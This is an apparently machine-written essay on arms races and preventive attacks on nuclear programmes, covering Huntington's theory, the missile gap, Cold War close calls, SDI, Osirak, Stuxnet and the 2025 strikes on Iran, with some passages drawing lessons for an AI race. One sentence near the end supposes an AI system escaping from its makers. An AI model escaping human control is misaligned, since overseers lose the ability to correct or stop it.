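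The test is hard to apply at the time, because governments often don't know what a rival wants or even how strong it is. In 1914 the Germans thought the French army had 121,000 more men than their own, while the French thought the German army had 134,000 more than theirs.

In a model by Fearon, two evenly matched states may arm until neither could gain enough from a sudden further build-up to make an attack worthwhile. If reaching that point would cost too much, they fight at the outset instead. Peace is more likely when technology favours defence and neither state is eager to expand. When the states differ enough in wealth or ambition, an arms race can end in peace or war.

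### Races in numbers and races in quality

Huntington also thought that quantitative arms races, in which rivals build more of the same weapons, were more likely to end in war than qualitative races, in which they replace their weapons with better ones.

A quantitative race takes a growing share of money and people from civilian life, and governments stir up hostility towards the rival to justify the sacrifice. A side that falls well behind rarely catches up, so a side that expects to fall well behind may be tempted to attack before it does. A qualitative race costs less because new weapons replace old ones. British naval spending fell from £35.5 million in 1903–04 to £32.2 million in 1908–09, even though Britain introduced the revolutionary battleship *Dreadnought* during that period.

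Huntington compared a qualitative race to "a series of hundred yard dashes", each from a fresh starting line. A new weapon makes the leader's old ones less valuable, which gives the weaker side another chance. France launched its first ironclad warship in 1859, a year before Britain, and matched or led the much larger British navy in ironclads until 1865. By 1866 Britain had 19 to France's 13, and the two countries had not gone to war.

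Governments in an arms race constantly fear a decisive breakthrough by the other side, but Huntington thought this fear had "virtually no basis in recent experience". Scientists working separately on the same problem tend to solve it at about the same time. A new weapon also takes years to produce in quantity, which gives the rival time to start its own programme. The Soviet Union exploded an atomic bomb four years after the United States, but was only ten months behind with a hydrogen weapon.

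The historical support for this theory is thin. Huntington listed 13 arms races, 12 of which were over by 1987, when editors at the Federation of American Scientists reprinted his essay and classified the races. Four of the six purely quantitative races had led to war, compared with one of the six that involved quality. But those five races led to only two wars, the World Wars, so this comparison has the same weakness as Wallace's. Huntington also thought that a race was most dangerous at the beginning. The races that led to war lasted only three to seven years, but that is partly because war ended them.

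Nuclear weapons weaken the case for competing in quality. Once both sides have a second-strike capability, a few hundred more missiles may change little, but an invention that could destroy or intercept those missiles might leave one side defenceless. *Military Technology Races* (Koubi, 1999) gives the example of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s. If it had succeeded, it might have made the Soviet arsenal much less valuable and the United States dominant. Huntington, however, had expected an effective anti-missile weapon to disturb the peace much less than a huge programme of bomb shelters.

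Intriligator and Brito (1984), in *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?*, modelled a missile war between two nuclear states. In their model, an arms race can lead to war or peace, depending on the weapons each side has at the start and end. Mutual disarmament can also lead to either. They found that a qualitative race can make a crisis less stable. Mayer (1986), in *Arms Races and War Initiation*, objected that their results depend on questionable assumptions about when a state would launch a nuclear attack and what the war would be like.

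Much of the disagreement is about timing. Huntington's argument works only if rivals can match an invention before its owner exploits it, and don't attack out of fear that they will be too late.

### From warships to AI

An AI race might not appear in data like these. Under Miller's rules, a build-up counts only if both rivals expand their military budgets or forces, but private companies do much of the spending on AI. The studies also measure only war, so they provide no evidence about catastrophic accidents or loss of control, and very little about lasting domination.

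A mutual build-up between rivals is a warning sign of war, but most confrontations that follow one end without war. The evidence that military spending deters other states is weak, and the evidence that it provokes them is open to the selection problem. Anyone who argues that racing China would keep the peace, or that it would bring war, therefore has to make the case from the particular circumstances, as Glaser recommends.

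Huntington's distinction between quantitative and qualitative arms races is useful for AI, although an AI race is both. Companies compete in quantity by building data centres and in quality by developing better models. The short lag between American and Chinese models fits Huntington's view that rivals soon match each other's inventions.

But Huntington assumed each dash starts afresh. If AI systems take over AI research, the winner of one dash would start the next one ahead. He also assumed a new weapon takes years to produce in quantity, but a developer with enough computing power could run many copies of a new model at once. Either difference could make a breakthrough decisive before a rival had time to respond. The nearest precedent in Huntington's history is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, which he regarded as a rare exception.

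## Did the nuclear arms race make the world safer?

Statistical studies of hundreds of disputes leave this question open, and a single race cannot settle it. But historians know the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union better than any other. They can often compare what one side believed about its rival with what the rival was doing. They also have evidence on accidents, which the statistical studies leave out.

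### A race with one runner

Fear of Germany drove the American atomic bomb project at the start. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs on the United States in 1943, a year before American bombs would be ready. He had no access to intelligence about the German programme and assumed that German physicists knew what the Americans knew.

The Germans did know most of it, but they judged a bomb to be much harder to build. According to the Nuclear Museum, they had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, and they never set up an industrial programme like the American one.

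The Allies learned slowly that Germany's bomb project was making no real progress. British intelligence had concluded this by the end of 1943. It could easily follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's most famous physicist, and saw no sign of the factories that a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely but that he could not treat the matter as closed. In February Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress that the country was "probably in a race with the enemy", but by June he was describing the race in the past tense.

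In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission that searched captured German laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Groves was not fully convinced until the spring of 1945.

Work on the atomic bomb did not slow down once it was clear that Germany was not a competitor. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left the Los Alamos laboratory at that point. The United States tested the first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and in August it dropped two on Japan, which was far from building its own.

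It was reasonable for the United States to accelerate its bomb programme in 1942, because a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been a disaster and nobody in Washington could rule it out. But Groves's standard of proof would have justified carrying on whatever the evidence, because no intelligence service can prove that a secret programme does not exist. A government that races until it is certain that its rival has stopped may therefore continue after the rival has done so.

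### Phantom bombers and missiles

The Baruch Plan for international control had already failed when the Soviet atomic test of 1949 set off the American debate about the hydrogen bomb. A committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer unanimously advised against developing it, but President Truman ordered the work to proceed in January 1950. The United States tested its first hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a less advanced weapon within ten months but did not test a full hydrogen bomb until 1955.

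The hawks were probably right that American restraint would not have stopped the Soviet hydrogen bomb. Soviet scientists had been working on one since 1948. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design it and later became a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or as stupidity, and would have pressed on either way. But the opponents of a crash programme may have been right that the United States would be safe without one, because its large stock of atomic bombs could deter a Soviet hydrogen attack.

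Over the next decade the United States twice raced against forces that did not exist. The first scare began at a Soviet air display in 1955. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the Soviets seem to have flown the same ten Bison heavy bombers past the reviewing stand in different formations. Observers thought they had seen at least 20, and analysts who allowed for aircraft under repair inferred a fleet of up to 40. The display intensified the push for faster American bomber production, according to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2012).

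U-2 spy planes, which first flew over the Soviet Union in 1956, found far fewer bombers than expected, so the White House turned down Air Force requests for more B-52s. The Soviet Union built only about 90 Bison bombers in all.

The second scare followed the first Soviet test of an intercontinental missile, in August 1957, and the launch of Sputnik that October. In early 1960, American agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 of these missiles ready to launch by mid-1961 (*National Intelligence Estimate*, reprinted by the U.S. State Department). They cut the figure sharply in September 1961 (*Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, U.S. State Department). Two years later, according to the State Department, analysts had established that the first type of Soviet missile had been deployed on only four launchers, all at one site.

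| Judgement | Soviet long-range missile launchers in 1961 |
|---|---|
| American estimate, early 1960 | 140–200 |
| Air Force intelligence, September 1961 | About 50 |
| American estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Later finding | 4 |

In the U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61*, the head of Air Force intelligence dissented from the lower estimate of Soviet missile strength, partly because he thought Moscow's aggressive foreign policy indicated a substantial missile force. But Khrushchev's boasts hid his weakness.

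The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) concludes that the analysts' estimates contributed to the scare but did not cause it, since the surge in Soviet missile tests and space flights had also impressed officials and the public. The CIA (1975) blames a huge gap in information, which spies, intercepted signals and photographs closed only in late 1961.

John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a missile gap in the Soviet Union's favour, and learned as president that it did not exist. His administration still built more than 1,000 long-range missiles. Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known Soviet plans more accurately. But misjudgement cannot be the whole explanation, because the programme continued after the error was discovered. Military lobbying and the politics of looking strong probably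 mattered too.

The Soviet Union was behind by then. It tried to make up some of the difference by placing shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962, and then expanded its long-range force until it had roughly caught up by about 1970. American analysts underestimated that later build-up, as the strategist Albert Wohlstetter pointed out, so governments that misjudge a rival do not always exaggerate its strength.

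### When more weapons stop mattering

Some of this building may have made war less likely. Suppose that an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each of the defender's launchers, and that each attempt is independent of the others:

| Defender's launchers | Chance that the attacker destroys them all | Average number that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 0.2 |
| 40 | 13% | 2 |
| 400 | Almost zero | 20 |

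A state with four launchers could lose them all in a single attack, so in a crisis either side might be tempted to strike first. With 400, the state could still retaliate after being attacked, which is called a second-strike capability. Twenty surviving missiles could destroy the attacker's largest cities, so attacking would be irrational for any leader who cares about those cities. Submarines provide the same protection with far fewer weapons, because an attacker can't find them.

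Once each side can destroy the other's cities even after being attacked first, a condition theorists call mutual vulnerability, neither gains much by racing further. A state that doubles its arsenal still cannot protect its cities, because its rival can retaliate without matching the increase.

New technology can upset this balance. In the 1970s both sides began putting several accurate warheads on each missile. If a missile carries ten warheads and it takes two to destroy a launcher, one missile can destroy five launchers, which gives an advantage to whoever fires first, at least against weapons on land. Missile defences can also upset the balance, because an attacker might hope to shoot down the few missiles that survived its strike. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the two governments therefore agreed to limit their defences and leave themselves open to retaliation.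 Their safety rested partly on these limits as well as on weapons such as submarines.

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that nuclear weapons make any government that has them cautious, because nobody can mistake how destructive a nuclear war would be. The best evidence that the race was safe is that the superpowers never fought each other openly during four decades of hostility, although millions of people died in wars in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan.

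### Close calls

Mutual vulnerability deters leaders who control their forces and know what is happening. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev met that description. American ships dropped small signalling charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one crew member's account, the captain wanted to fire the torpedo until another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped calm him. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 without permission from Moscow. Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace near Alaska, and American fighters carrying nuclear missiles took off to protect it.

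Two more scares came in the autumn of 1983. On 26 September a new Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more than five. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds.

In November 1983 NATO practised the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Soviet commanders put some of their nuclear-capable aircraft in Eastern Europe on alert, and an American general, Leonard Perroots, chose not to respond in kind. A secret American review concluded in 1990 that the United States might have inadvertently put its relations with the Soviet Union on "a hair trigger". Some historians think the review exaggerated the danger.

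Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, looked for less famous incidents in American military records for his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. He wanted to test two theories. One was that careful organisations can run dangerous technology almost without accidents if they have enough backups and training, and learn from their mistakes. The other was that accidents are bound to happen in systems so complex and tightly linked that a fault can spread before anyone understands it.

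Nuclear forces should have been a good case for the first theory, but Sagan found more support for the second. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm. The alarm was wired incorrectly at an airfield in Wisconsin, so pilots there ran to their nuclear-armed fighters, thinking war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

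Safety measures sometimes created new dangers. The Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that if contact with the base failed, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. In January 1968, one of these bombers crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. The conventional explosives in the bombs detonated but did not cause a nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion could have cut contact with the base and looked like the start of a Soviet attack.

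These incidents show that the danger did not come only from leaders' decisions, which are the focus of deterrence theory, even though an optimist can point out that somebody stopped every one of them. Petrov could not have started a war by himself, since officers above him would still have had to believe the alarm and Soviet leaders would have had to order a launch.

Survival also does not prove that the risk was low. An observer in 1949 might have thought the annual chance of nuclear war was equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%. Forty years without nuclear war would follow 96% of the time if the lower figure were right, and 45% of the time if the higher one were. After those 40 years, the observer should raise the probability of the lower figure from 50% to only 68%. At the usual 95% confidence level, 40 years without nuclear war are compatible with an annual risk as high as 7%. Researchers also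 cannot compare the Cold War with one that had fewer weapons or earlier treaties.

### Did Reagan win by racing?

The case for escalation often rests on how the Cold War ended. President Reagan expanded American nuclear forces and in March 1983 announced the missile-defence programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Writers such as Peter Schweizer and Grover Norquist credit American pressure with the Soviet defeat. One version of this argument is that Soviet leaders made concessions because SDI convinced them that their economy could not sustain another technological race. The Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* reports that Gerold Yonas, the programme's first chief scientist, always felt that SDI had played some role. Raymond Garthoff, Matthew Evangelista and others think that the decisive changes came from inside the Soviet Union.

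Most histories of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) rely almost entirely on American sources, as Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative* points out. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* uses the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee. These papers contain little support for the claim that SDI forced Soviet concessions.

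After an agreement in November 1984, the Soviet Union returned to arms talks without changing its main positions. Its military planners did not specifically take SDI into account until about 1985. In July 1985 the defence industry won approval for two large packages of research on missile defence and space weapons. Few of the projects were new and most never got beyond paper, which counts against the hawks' account of an expensive race. Podvig finds no evidence that SDI, or the response to it, substantially increased the burden of Soviet military spending.

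Soviet experts also doubted that SDI would work. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototype beam weapons were unlikely to be in place before about 2000. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Soviet negotiators offered deep cuts in offensive weapons, then withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit SDI.

Two days later the Politburo asked for ways to defeat American defences. Engineers proposed better decoys, weapons to attack the defensive satellites, and missiles with shorter engine burns. One design would have split a large missile into eight stages early in its flight, to give the defence more targets. Most of these ideas were fairly cheap and used proven technology. Once Soviet leaders had them in reserve, they were confident enough to stop insisting on limits to SDI.

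Podvig concludes that the US Strategic Defense Initiative made disarmament harder and strengthened the Soviet officials who wanted to keep racing. Negotiation had the opposite effect. Before the test launch of a laser-weapon spacecraft in May 1987, Soviet officials cancelled experiments that might have looked like weapons tests. All work on the spacecraft's successor had stopped by September.

Podvig's evidence is about SDI. Hawks have a stronger example in the medium-range missiles that the United States began placing in Western Europe in late 1983. The Soviet Union walked out of arms talks in protest, but four years later it signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which it destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846. Without its missiles in Europe, the United States would have had much less to trade.

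However, the Soviet response changed much more than the American pressure did. Under Yuri Andropov in 1983, Moscow answered pressure with a walkout and a military alert. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, inherited a stagnating economy and wanted to spend less on weapons. Reagan had also become less threatening. At their first summit, in Geneva in 1985, they declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits this declaration with helping prepare the way for later treaties.

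American pressure probably made the old Soviet policy harder to sustain. But disarmament also required a Soviet leader who wanted to abandon that policy and an American president willing to negotiate. Anyone who credits the pressure should also weigh the dangers it created in 1983.

### What remains of the limits

The number of nuclear warheads in the world peaked at about 70,300 in 1986, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). Most of the reduction since then came in the 1990s, after the race had ended. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that there were about 12,187 in January 2026, and that Russia and the United States held almost 86% of them. The total is still falling, but only because those two countries are dismantling retired warheads. The number available for use rose by about 130 in a year to 9,745. China's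 arsenal grew from about 600 to 620.

The New START treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving American and Russian long-range nuclear forces without treaty limits for the first time since 1972. It had allowed each country to deploy up to 1,550 warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that both arsenals could nearly double if each country loaded its missiles and bombers to capacity, though it considers this highly unlikely. The United States could put hundreds of stored weapons on its bombers within days or weeks, but adding warheads to its submarines would take many months.

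An informal, conditional restraint has replaced the New START treaty. In September 2025, President Putin proposed that both countries keep to the treaty's limits for another year. According to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026), the United States never formally replied, because President Trump wanted a better treaty. Russia's foreign minister then said that his country would respect the limits only as long as the United States did. Six months later, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told Kommersant that he knew of no American breach but saw many signs that the United States was preparing to expand its arsenal (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

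China refuses to join talks on reductions while its arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. In November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi repeated the Geneva formula at a summit in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. But they set no timetable and announced no talks on arms control, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

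### What other technologies lack

Even this loose restraint depends on features that few other technologies share. Governments can count missile silos, submarines and bombers from space. American officials used such methods, without inspectors in Russia, to judge that Russia might briefly have exceeded New START's warhead limit in 2024. Yet belief in the missile gap lasted four years, even though missiles are large and stand in fixed places. Satellite images can show where a data centre is, but not what the AI models inside can do, or whether a laboratory is making vaccines or engineered viruses.

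Nuclear forces also change slowly. Soviet planners expected to deploy their responses to SDI around the mid-1990s, more than a decade after Reagan's speech, and that would still have been soon enough. The slow pace also gave diplomats time to negotiate. AI developers release stronger models every few months, so a rival that needed ten years to respond would face a very different technology by then.

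Finally, the threat of nuclear retaliation is clear. Radar and satellites can usually show where a missile came from, and everyone knows roughly what would follow. The victim of a cyberattack or a deliberate epidemic may not know whom to punish. And no threat of retaliation can deter a virus or an AI system that has escaped from the people who made it.

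## Why do states attack a rival's programme, and does it work?

Deterrence applies to a rival that already has the weapon. Before then, a state can try to stop the rival from getting it. To do this, governments since the 1940s have bombed reactors, sabotaged machinery, killed scientists and invaded Iraq. Nearly all these attacks were preventive, driven by fear of what the rival might be able to do in a few years.

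### A promise the stronger side won't keep

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should always be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives reasons why governments that understand this still fight. One is the commitment problem, in which a declining state may prefer to fight now if it cannot trust its rival to keep a deal later.

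Suppose two states are bargaining over a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, and the winner of a war keeps the prize to the end. The declining state has a 0.7 chance of winning today but only 0.3 tomorrow, and it loses 0.1 by fighting. War today is therefore worth 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3 to it.

Both states would gain from a deal that gave the declining state 0.7 of the prize in each period, or 1.4 in total, because neither would suffer the losses of a war. But tomorrow the declining state could get only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 by fighting, so the rising state will offer it only 0.2 then. Even if the rising state hands over the whole prize today, peace is worth at most 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 to the declining state, which is less than it expects from attacking now, so it attacks.

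A smaller shift in power would leave room for a deal. If the declining state's chance of winning tomorrow were 0.5, it could count on a payoff of 0.4 tomorrow, and peace could be worth as much as 1.4. In this example, a deal is possible if that chance is above 0.4.

A declining state may attack a rising rival even when neither has misread the other. Fearon stresses that such a state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, and need not expect the rival to attack later. German leaders in 1914 were willing to risk a general war partly because Russian military power was growing. Russia might have liked to promise not to use that power against Austrian interests in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, because the Germans also hoped that Russia would back down. The essay *Will competition over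 advanced AI lead to war* applies the same reasoning to a state that is close to superintelligence.

In the example, the rising state takes everything it can get tomorrow. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, asks when even the most generous deal that a rising state would keep is too little to prevent an attack. In one version of his model, war permanently destroys a share d of whatever the two sides are fighting over, and both care a great deal about the future. The declining state then attacks if

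fall in its chance of winning > d ÷ (1 − d).

| Share of the prize that war destroys | Fall in the chance of winning that triggers an attack |
|---|---|
| 10% | More than 11 percentage points |
| 25% | More than 33 points |
| 40% | More than 67 points |
| 50% or more | No fall is large enough |

A state that already has a nuclear arsenal is a poor target. States are most tempted to attack just before a rival gets its first bomb, when a large shift in power is coming but war would still do fairly little damage. Levy, in *Preventive War*, likewise considers the nuclear threshold the clearest case in which a limited shift in power can provoke an attack.

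Powell also describes a state attacking because deterring a rival indefinitely can cost more than a war. Suppose deterrence costs 2 a year and the government discounts future costs by 5% a year. Deterring the rival for ever then costs 40 in today's terms, so a war that would remove the threat for 30 looks cheaper. But if the rival recovers and the state has to attack again every ten years, the total rises to about 78. The comparison therefore depends largely on whether an attack ends the programme or only interrupts it.

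A rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by limiting its own strength. Fearon compares this to the old European practice of compensation, in which a power that gained territory let its rivals make similar gains. A state with a nuclear programme could dismantle part of it under inspection. But it would have to trust the other side not to attack or make new demands once it was weaker, so both sides can face a commitment problem.

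### Attacking a programme that may not exist

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) starts from the observation that rapid shifts in power usually happen because a government has decided to build weapons, and much less often because its economy has grown. If rivals could see every such decision as soon as it was made, they could deter the government from building by threatening to attack, and peace would hold. But a state that can hide its work may hope to finish the weapon before its rivals can stop it. The rivals know this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is building one.

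A hypothetical example shows how this leads to mistaken wars. Suppose a rival's bomb would do a government 100 units of harm, and a war to prevent it would do 20. The government gains by attacking whenever it thinks the chance of a secret programme is above 20%. If it attacks at just over 20%, and its suspicions are about right on average, about four out of five of these wars will be against states with no secret programme. If better weapons then cut the harm from war to 5, the government will attack on a suspicion of just over 5%, and about 19 out of 20 wars will be against such states. Debs and Monteiro similarly conclude that more effective preventive wars are more likely to hit states that are not building weapons.

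Their leading example is the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. By then UN inspectors had been back in the country for almost four months and had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its programme in 1991. Saddam Hussein had left some doubt about his weapons, partly to deter Iran.

Debs and Monteiro argue that a rational government could have attacked under that much uncertainty, contrary to the common view that the war resulted from misperception and irrational decisions. The political scientist David Lake put more weight on error, arguing in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010) that the Bush administration read the evidence to fit its beliefs and gave little thought to what it would cost to govern Iraq after a victory.

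These explanations are compatible, because a government that expects to lose little in a war will attack on weak evidence. The invasion and the violence that followed killed well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians, and a few more months of inspections would have done very little harm by comparison.

### Where the law draws the line

International law reflects some of this worry about attacks on suspicion. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other, except when the Security Council authorises it or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers take those words literally, so that a state must wait until an attack has begun. Many others accept anticipatory self-defence against an imminent attack.

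The classic test for self-defence comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote that the need must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

A preventive attack fails this test almost by definition. In 2004 a panel of experts appointed by the UN secretary-general accepted that states may act against imminent threats, but said that a state worried about a more distant threat should take its case to the Security Council. The United States had tried to loosen the standard in 2002, arguing that attacks by terrorists or with hidden weapons come without a visible mobilisation. This argument has some merit, but it would also let almost any government attack a rival whose laboratories it could not see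 into.

### Attacks that governments decided against

After 1945, conditions seemed ideal for an American preventive war against the Soviet Union. The United States had a nuclear monopoly, expected to lose it, and did not trust Stalin. Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) shows that attacking first had more support among American officials and military officers than later generations assumed. In a public speech in August 1950, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, suggested starting a war to compel cooperation for peace, but the Truman administration quickly disowned the speech.

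The US government had practical as well as moral reasons to hold back. In 1947 it had only 13 atomic bombs. NSC 68, a major policy review in 1950, judged that even a powerful atomic attack would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender, and that Soviet forces could still overrun much of Western Europe. It also called a surprise attack repugnant to many Americans. President Eisenhower reconsidered preventive war after the Soviet Union had tested thermonuclear weapons, and his administration also rejected it.

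John F. Kennedy seriously considered stopping China from getting the bomb. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), by the historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, describes how he told his negotiator in Moscow in July 1963 to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China or tolerate an American attack. Khrushchev was not interested. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, then argued that a few Chinese bombs would change the balance of power very little, and that China could rebuild whatever the Americans destroyed. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it unprovoked. China tested its first bomb the next month.

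American intelligence had expected China's first atomic bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium. Bombers might therefore have missed some of the most important plants. The worst fears of 1964 also proved wrong. China kept a small arsenal for decades, and an American president visited Beijing within eight years.

North Korea is a better example for hawks. In 1994 the Clinton administration prepared plans to bomb the reactor at Yongbyon, but it feared that North Korea would respond by shelling Seoul. It instead made a deal that froze North Korea's plutonium production for eight years. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly pursuing enrichment, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Whether bombing Yongbyon would have led to a better outcome depends mainly on whether it would have started a second Korean War.

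### What the raids achieved

An attack can delay a rival's programme but also make the rival more determined to finish it, or start a war whose harm outweighs the benefit of the delay. Even the delay can be hard to measure, as with the Allied attacks on German heavy-water supplies in Norway during the Second World War. Norwegian commandos wrecked the equipment at the Vemork plant in February 1943, American bombers hit the plant that November, and saboteurs sank a ferry carrying the remaining stock in February 1944, killing 18 people. The attacks deprived German physicists of a material they needed for a reactor, but Germany had already decided not to build an industrial bomb programme, so the delay probably made no difference to the war.

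In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied when states attacked nuclear programmes, or seriously considered it, between 1941 and 2000. States were more likely to do either if they had already fought the other country, if its government was highly autocratic, and if the two had very different foreign policy interests. Their second article, *Attacking the Atom* (2011), found that some attacks had slowed the target's progress, directly through damage or indirectly by making foreign suppliers more cautious, but the effect was usually modest.

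There are too few cases to estimate precisely how well attacks work, and the first article shows why simply comparing attacked programmes with others would mislead. States mostly attack their worst enemies, who might have kept trying to build a bomb, or gone to war, even without an attack. They may also choose the programmes that are easiest to destroy, which would make attacks look more effective than they would be against harder targets.

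Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor near Baghdad, on 7 June 1981, is the most disputed case. Israeli aircraft destroyed the French-supplied reactor before it could start up, and Iraq did not retaliate. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid. Many Israelis and Americans came to see it as a model of a successful preventive strike.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer challenged this view in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on Iraqi sources. Before the raid, Iraq's nuclear work was drifting towards a weapons option without a firm decision or much organisation. Osirak was also a poor route to a bomb, because French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it. After the raid, Saddam launched a secret programme to enrich uranium and released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention to lead it. The staff grew from about 400 to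 7,000 over the next decade, according to one widely repeated estimate.

Defenders of the raid reply that it still delayed an Iraqi bomb. Braut-Hegghammer accepts that enrichment was a slower and harder route than plutonium, and Iraq had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Dick Cheney, then the American defence secretary, thanked the Israeli air force commander for making the 1991 Gulf War easier. The length of any delay depends on what Iraq would have done with Osirak. The raid may have prevented an Iraqi bomb in the 1980s if Saddam would have found a way to divert plutonium from the reactor. But if inspectors and French staff would have stopped him, the raid turned a visible and disorganised effort into a hidden and determined one.

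Iraq hid its nuclear work, which made the next attack harder. American planners entered the 1991 war with two Iraqi nuclear sites on their target list, but inspectors later found more than 20. By then Iraq was close to being able to make a bomb. Inspectors destroyed much of what the bombing had missed, but they could do so only because Iraq had been defeated and the ceasefire forced it to let them in.

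The clearest success is Israel's air strike on Syria in September 2007, which destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building in its eastern desert with North Korean help. President George W. Bush had declined to bomb it because American intelligence, though sure that it was a reactor, had little evidence of the rest of a weapons programme. Syria did not retaliate, and there is no public evidence that it tried to build another reactor.

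This attack succeeded under unusual conditions. Syria depended on foreign help and had concentrated its effort in one building above ground. Israel also kept quiet about the attack for years, so President Bashar al-Assad could deny that anything important had happened and didn't have to respond. The civil war that broke out in 2011 would have made it very hard to restart the programme.

### Iran, from sabotage to war

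Iran's enemies have tried to stop its nuclear programme by almost every means short of invasion. In about 2009 the United States and Israel used a computer worm, Stuxnet, to attack the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz. The worm changed the speed at which the centrifuges spun until they broke, while showing the operators normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges there.

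Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme differ widely. David Sanger reported in the *New York Times* in 2012 that Obama administration officials put the delay at 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka argued in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) that any setback was small, since Iran replaced the broken machines and kept increasing its output of enriched uranium. The sabotage did not start a war, but American officials later blamed Iran for cyberattacks on Saudi Arabia's state oil company and on American banks.

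The 2015 nuclear deal delayed Iran's programme more clearly than Stuxnet did. Iran gave up about 98% of its enriched uranium, and American officials estimated that the time it needed to produce enough material for one bomb rose from two or three months to about a year. President Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018, although Iran was complying with it. In April 2021, days after an explosion at Natanz that Iran blamed on Israel, Iran began enriching uranium to 60%, close to the roughly 90% considered weapons grade.

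Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in nine days later. Together they destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, and Israel killed several leading nuclear scientists. Before the attack, American intelligence thought that Iran could build a bomb in three to six months if it chose to. The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say* reports that the estimate then rose to between nine months and a year, so by that measure the war added about six months to the time Iran would need.

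The estimate rose so little because Iran probably still has its uranium. It had about 440 kg enriched to 60%, enough for ten bombs if enriched further, and inspectors have not been able to check where it is. They think about half was in tunnels at Isfahan. Other damage is harder to measure. David Albright, a former UN weapons inspector, told Reuters that the deaths of so many scientists had made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, has argued that Iran would struggle to defend a rush for the bomb now that it has lost much of its air defence.

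At first the June 2025 attack looked contained. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire followed after 12 days. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2025) reported that its inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites by November.

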